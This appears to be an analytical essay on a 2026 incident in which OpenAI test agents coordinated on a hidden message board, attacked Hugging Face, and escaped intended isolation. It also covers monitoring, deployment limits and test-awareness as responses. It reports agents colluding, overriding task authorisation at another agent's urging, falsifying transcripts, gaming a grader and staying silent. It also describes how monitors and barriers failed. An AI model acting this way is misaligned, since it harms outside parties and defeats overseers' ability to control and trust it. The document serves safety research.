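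The message board had 53 contributors three hours after the first message and 76 after six. Many more joined when OpenAI launched new batches of agents. At first only about a fifth of the agents on the board took part in the attack. After one agent made a technical breakthrough on 11 July, the share quickly rose above 90 per cent. An averaged equation might fit that rise, but it couldn't predict when a single agent would make the breakthrough that started it.

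OpenAI quotes some agents that described the activity as unethical and left. Another paused because its task didn't authorise what it was about to do, then continued when a different agent told it to go ahead. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this kind of influence between agents.

No agent raised the alarm. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the probability that all stayed silent would have been about 6 in a million. If they had all acted alike, it would have been 99 per cent. The agents' behaviour may have been highly correlated, or each one's chance of reporting may have been far below 1 per cent. Either way, having many agents does not guarantee that one of them will report a problem.

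METR also describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. The regret bounds discussed earlier wouldn't apply to agents that take such risks, and they wouldn't include the damage to Hugging Face, a bystander.

The figures are somewhat uncertain. METR's investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, and a small part of the agents' activity was missing from its data. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them, and they caught those agents making mistakes.

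### What earlier tests had indicated

OpenAI had seen the behaviour before, on a smaller scale. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the shared service the agents had used, which happened to erase the messages. They then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

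After the incident, OpenAI also reviewed records from training. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data, had risen sharply, which someone tracking only the overall rate would have missed. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason, so short tests would have underestimated the problem.

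The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. At the time, no such monitors were running on these tests.

These signs showed that agents could communicate, but not that hundreds would work together. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists what she got wrong. Even after OpenAI's first announcement, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one had created several helpers. She also expected them to be stealing answers, and hadn't foreseen that they would make sacrifices for each other.

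Cotra now thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that this could eventually lead to a takeover. She bases this on how much worse the incident was than the cheating known six months earlier. That is a reason for concern, but two points are too few to establish how fast the trend is moving or whether it will continue.

### From one agent to ten thousand

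In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during the same test. This is a large improvement for each agent, but it may be much less reassuring for a large population of agents.

Suppose that safeguards reduce the chance of an agent starting a harmful project from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Among 10,000 independent agents, the expected number that start one falls from 500 to five, but the chance that at least one does remains above 99 per cent. If one agent starting a project is enough for others to join, the population is still dangerous unless the safeguards also make agents less likely to join.

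Testing agents one at a time can't easily rule this out. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of at least one starter among 10,000 agents is below 5 per cent, we would need about 580,000 test runs with no failures. The runs would also have to be independent and match deployment conditions.

### Monitoring and gradual deployment

One response is to try to catch harm early instead of relying on forecasts. OpenAI now requires automated monitors to read the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

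This procedure would probably have been fast enough in July. The agents posted 1,188 messages in the board's first three hours, or about 200 every half hour, and the main attack began more than two days later. The procedure would be too slow for a population that caused harm within minutes.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that at least 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained falsified entries. The falsifications it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more careful ones would be harder to detect. METR analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled its investigators. A monitor that is a copy of the model it watches may fail on the same inputs.

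A company can also increase the number of agents in stages. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it studied smaller ones. Increasing the number in stages works well if problems grow gradually with size, but less well near a threshold, because a population may behave well at 1,000 agents and badly at 2,000. Each stage also has to last long enough to include rare bad days.

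### Test populations

To find such thresholds before deployment, developers could build populations designed to go wrong. They could give agents some impossible tasks, let them exchange messages, and add a few committed agents that promote a harmful plan. They could then vary the size of the group and measure how many other agents join in. OpenAI plans to do more training and testing of interactions between agents, including training agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

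These experiments would reveal effects that don't appear in tests of single agents, but they can be dangerous. The July incident began as a test, and it harmed an outside company because the isolation failed. Test populations also can't easily include other companies' agents, which may behave differently. METR notes reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents too.

Incidents can supply some of the missing evidence if outsiders can study them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that independent researchers examine questions such as whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

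### Limits that make harm easier to bound

A third approach is to restrict what agents can do, so that we can calculate the worst case without predicting their behaviour. If each of 10,000 agents can spend at most $100, they can't spend more than $1 million in total, however strongly correlated their spending is. If the company divides them into 200 isolated groups of 50, no more than 50 agents can work together.

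Such a bound is only as reliable as the barrier it depends on. In July, OpenAI had intended each group to have one member, but the agents could communicate through a shared service. Agents can also affect others that run later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another model that found credential material left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to gain access.

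OpenAI's answer is to use several independent layers of protection. If two layers each fail 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 cases. If the failures have a correlation of 0.1, both fail about once in 900. A shared supplier, shared software, or a group of agents that is good at finding weaknesses of every kind could cause such a correlation.

Limits also make agents less useful. Agents that divide up a large project have to communicate, and OpenAI trains some of its models to do so. Limits still seem worthwhile when the harm would be irreversible, since monitoring may detect it too late and a test population may not reveal the threshold.

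Removing the cause can take less effort than either. OpenAI now trains agents to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. It could also have left out the 198 tasks that no model had solved, although the hardest tasks are often the most useful for measuring what a new model can do.

### Agents that recognise a test

A serious objection to all these tests is that agents may behave differently when the prompt or surroundings indicate that they are being tested. If they behave better, a test will underestimate the harm they would do in deployment.

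The July agents discussed at length in their written reasoning how the grader might work, so they clearly took account of the test. But this made their behaviour worse, since the supposed grader was the reason for the attack. Tests can therefore overstate or understate harm, so a developer can't correct the results simply by adding a safety margin.

Copies of one model make this harder to detect. If one copy can tell from some detail that it is being tested, most of the others probably can too, so 10,000 good results may be little better evidence than one. Developers can change such details and see whether behaviour changes, or read the agents' reasoning for mentions of being tested. Reading the reasoning worked in July because the agents wrote openly about their plans, and METR found that they showed little interest in hiding their reasoning even while they tried to falsify records of their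 actions. This method would stop working if future agents left such thoughts out of their written reasoning.
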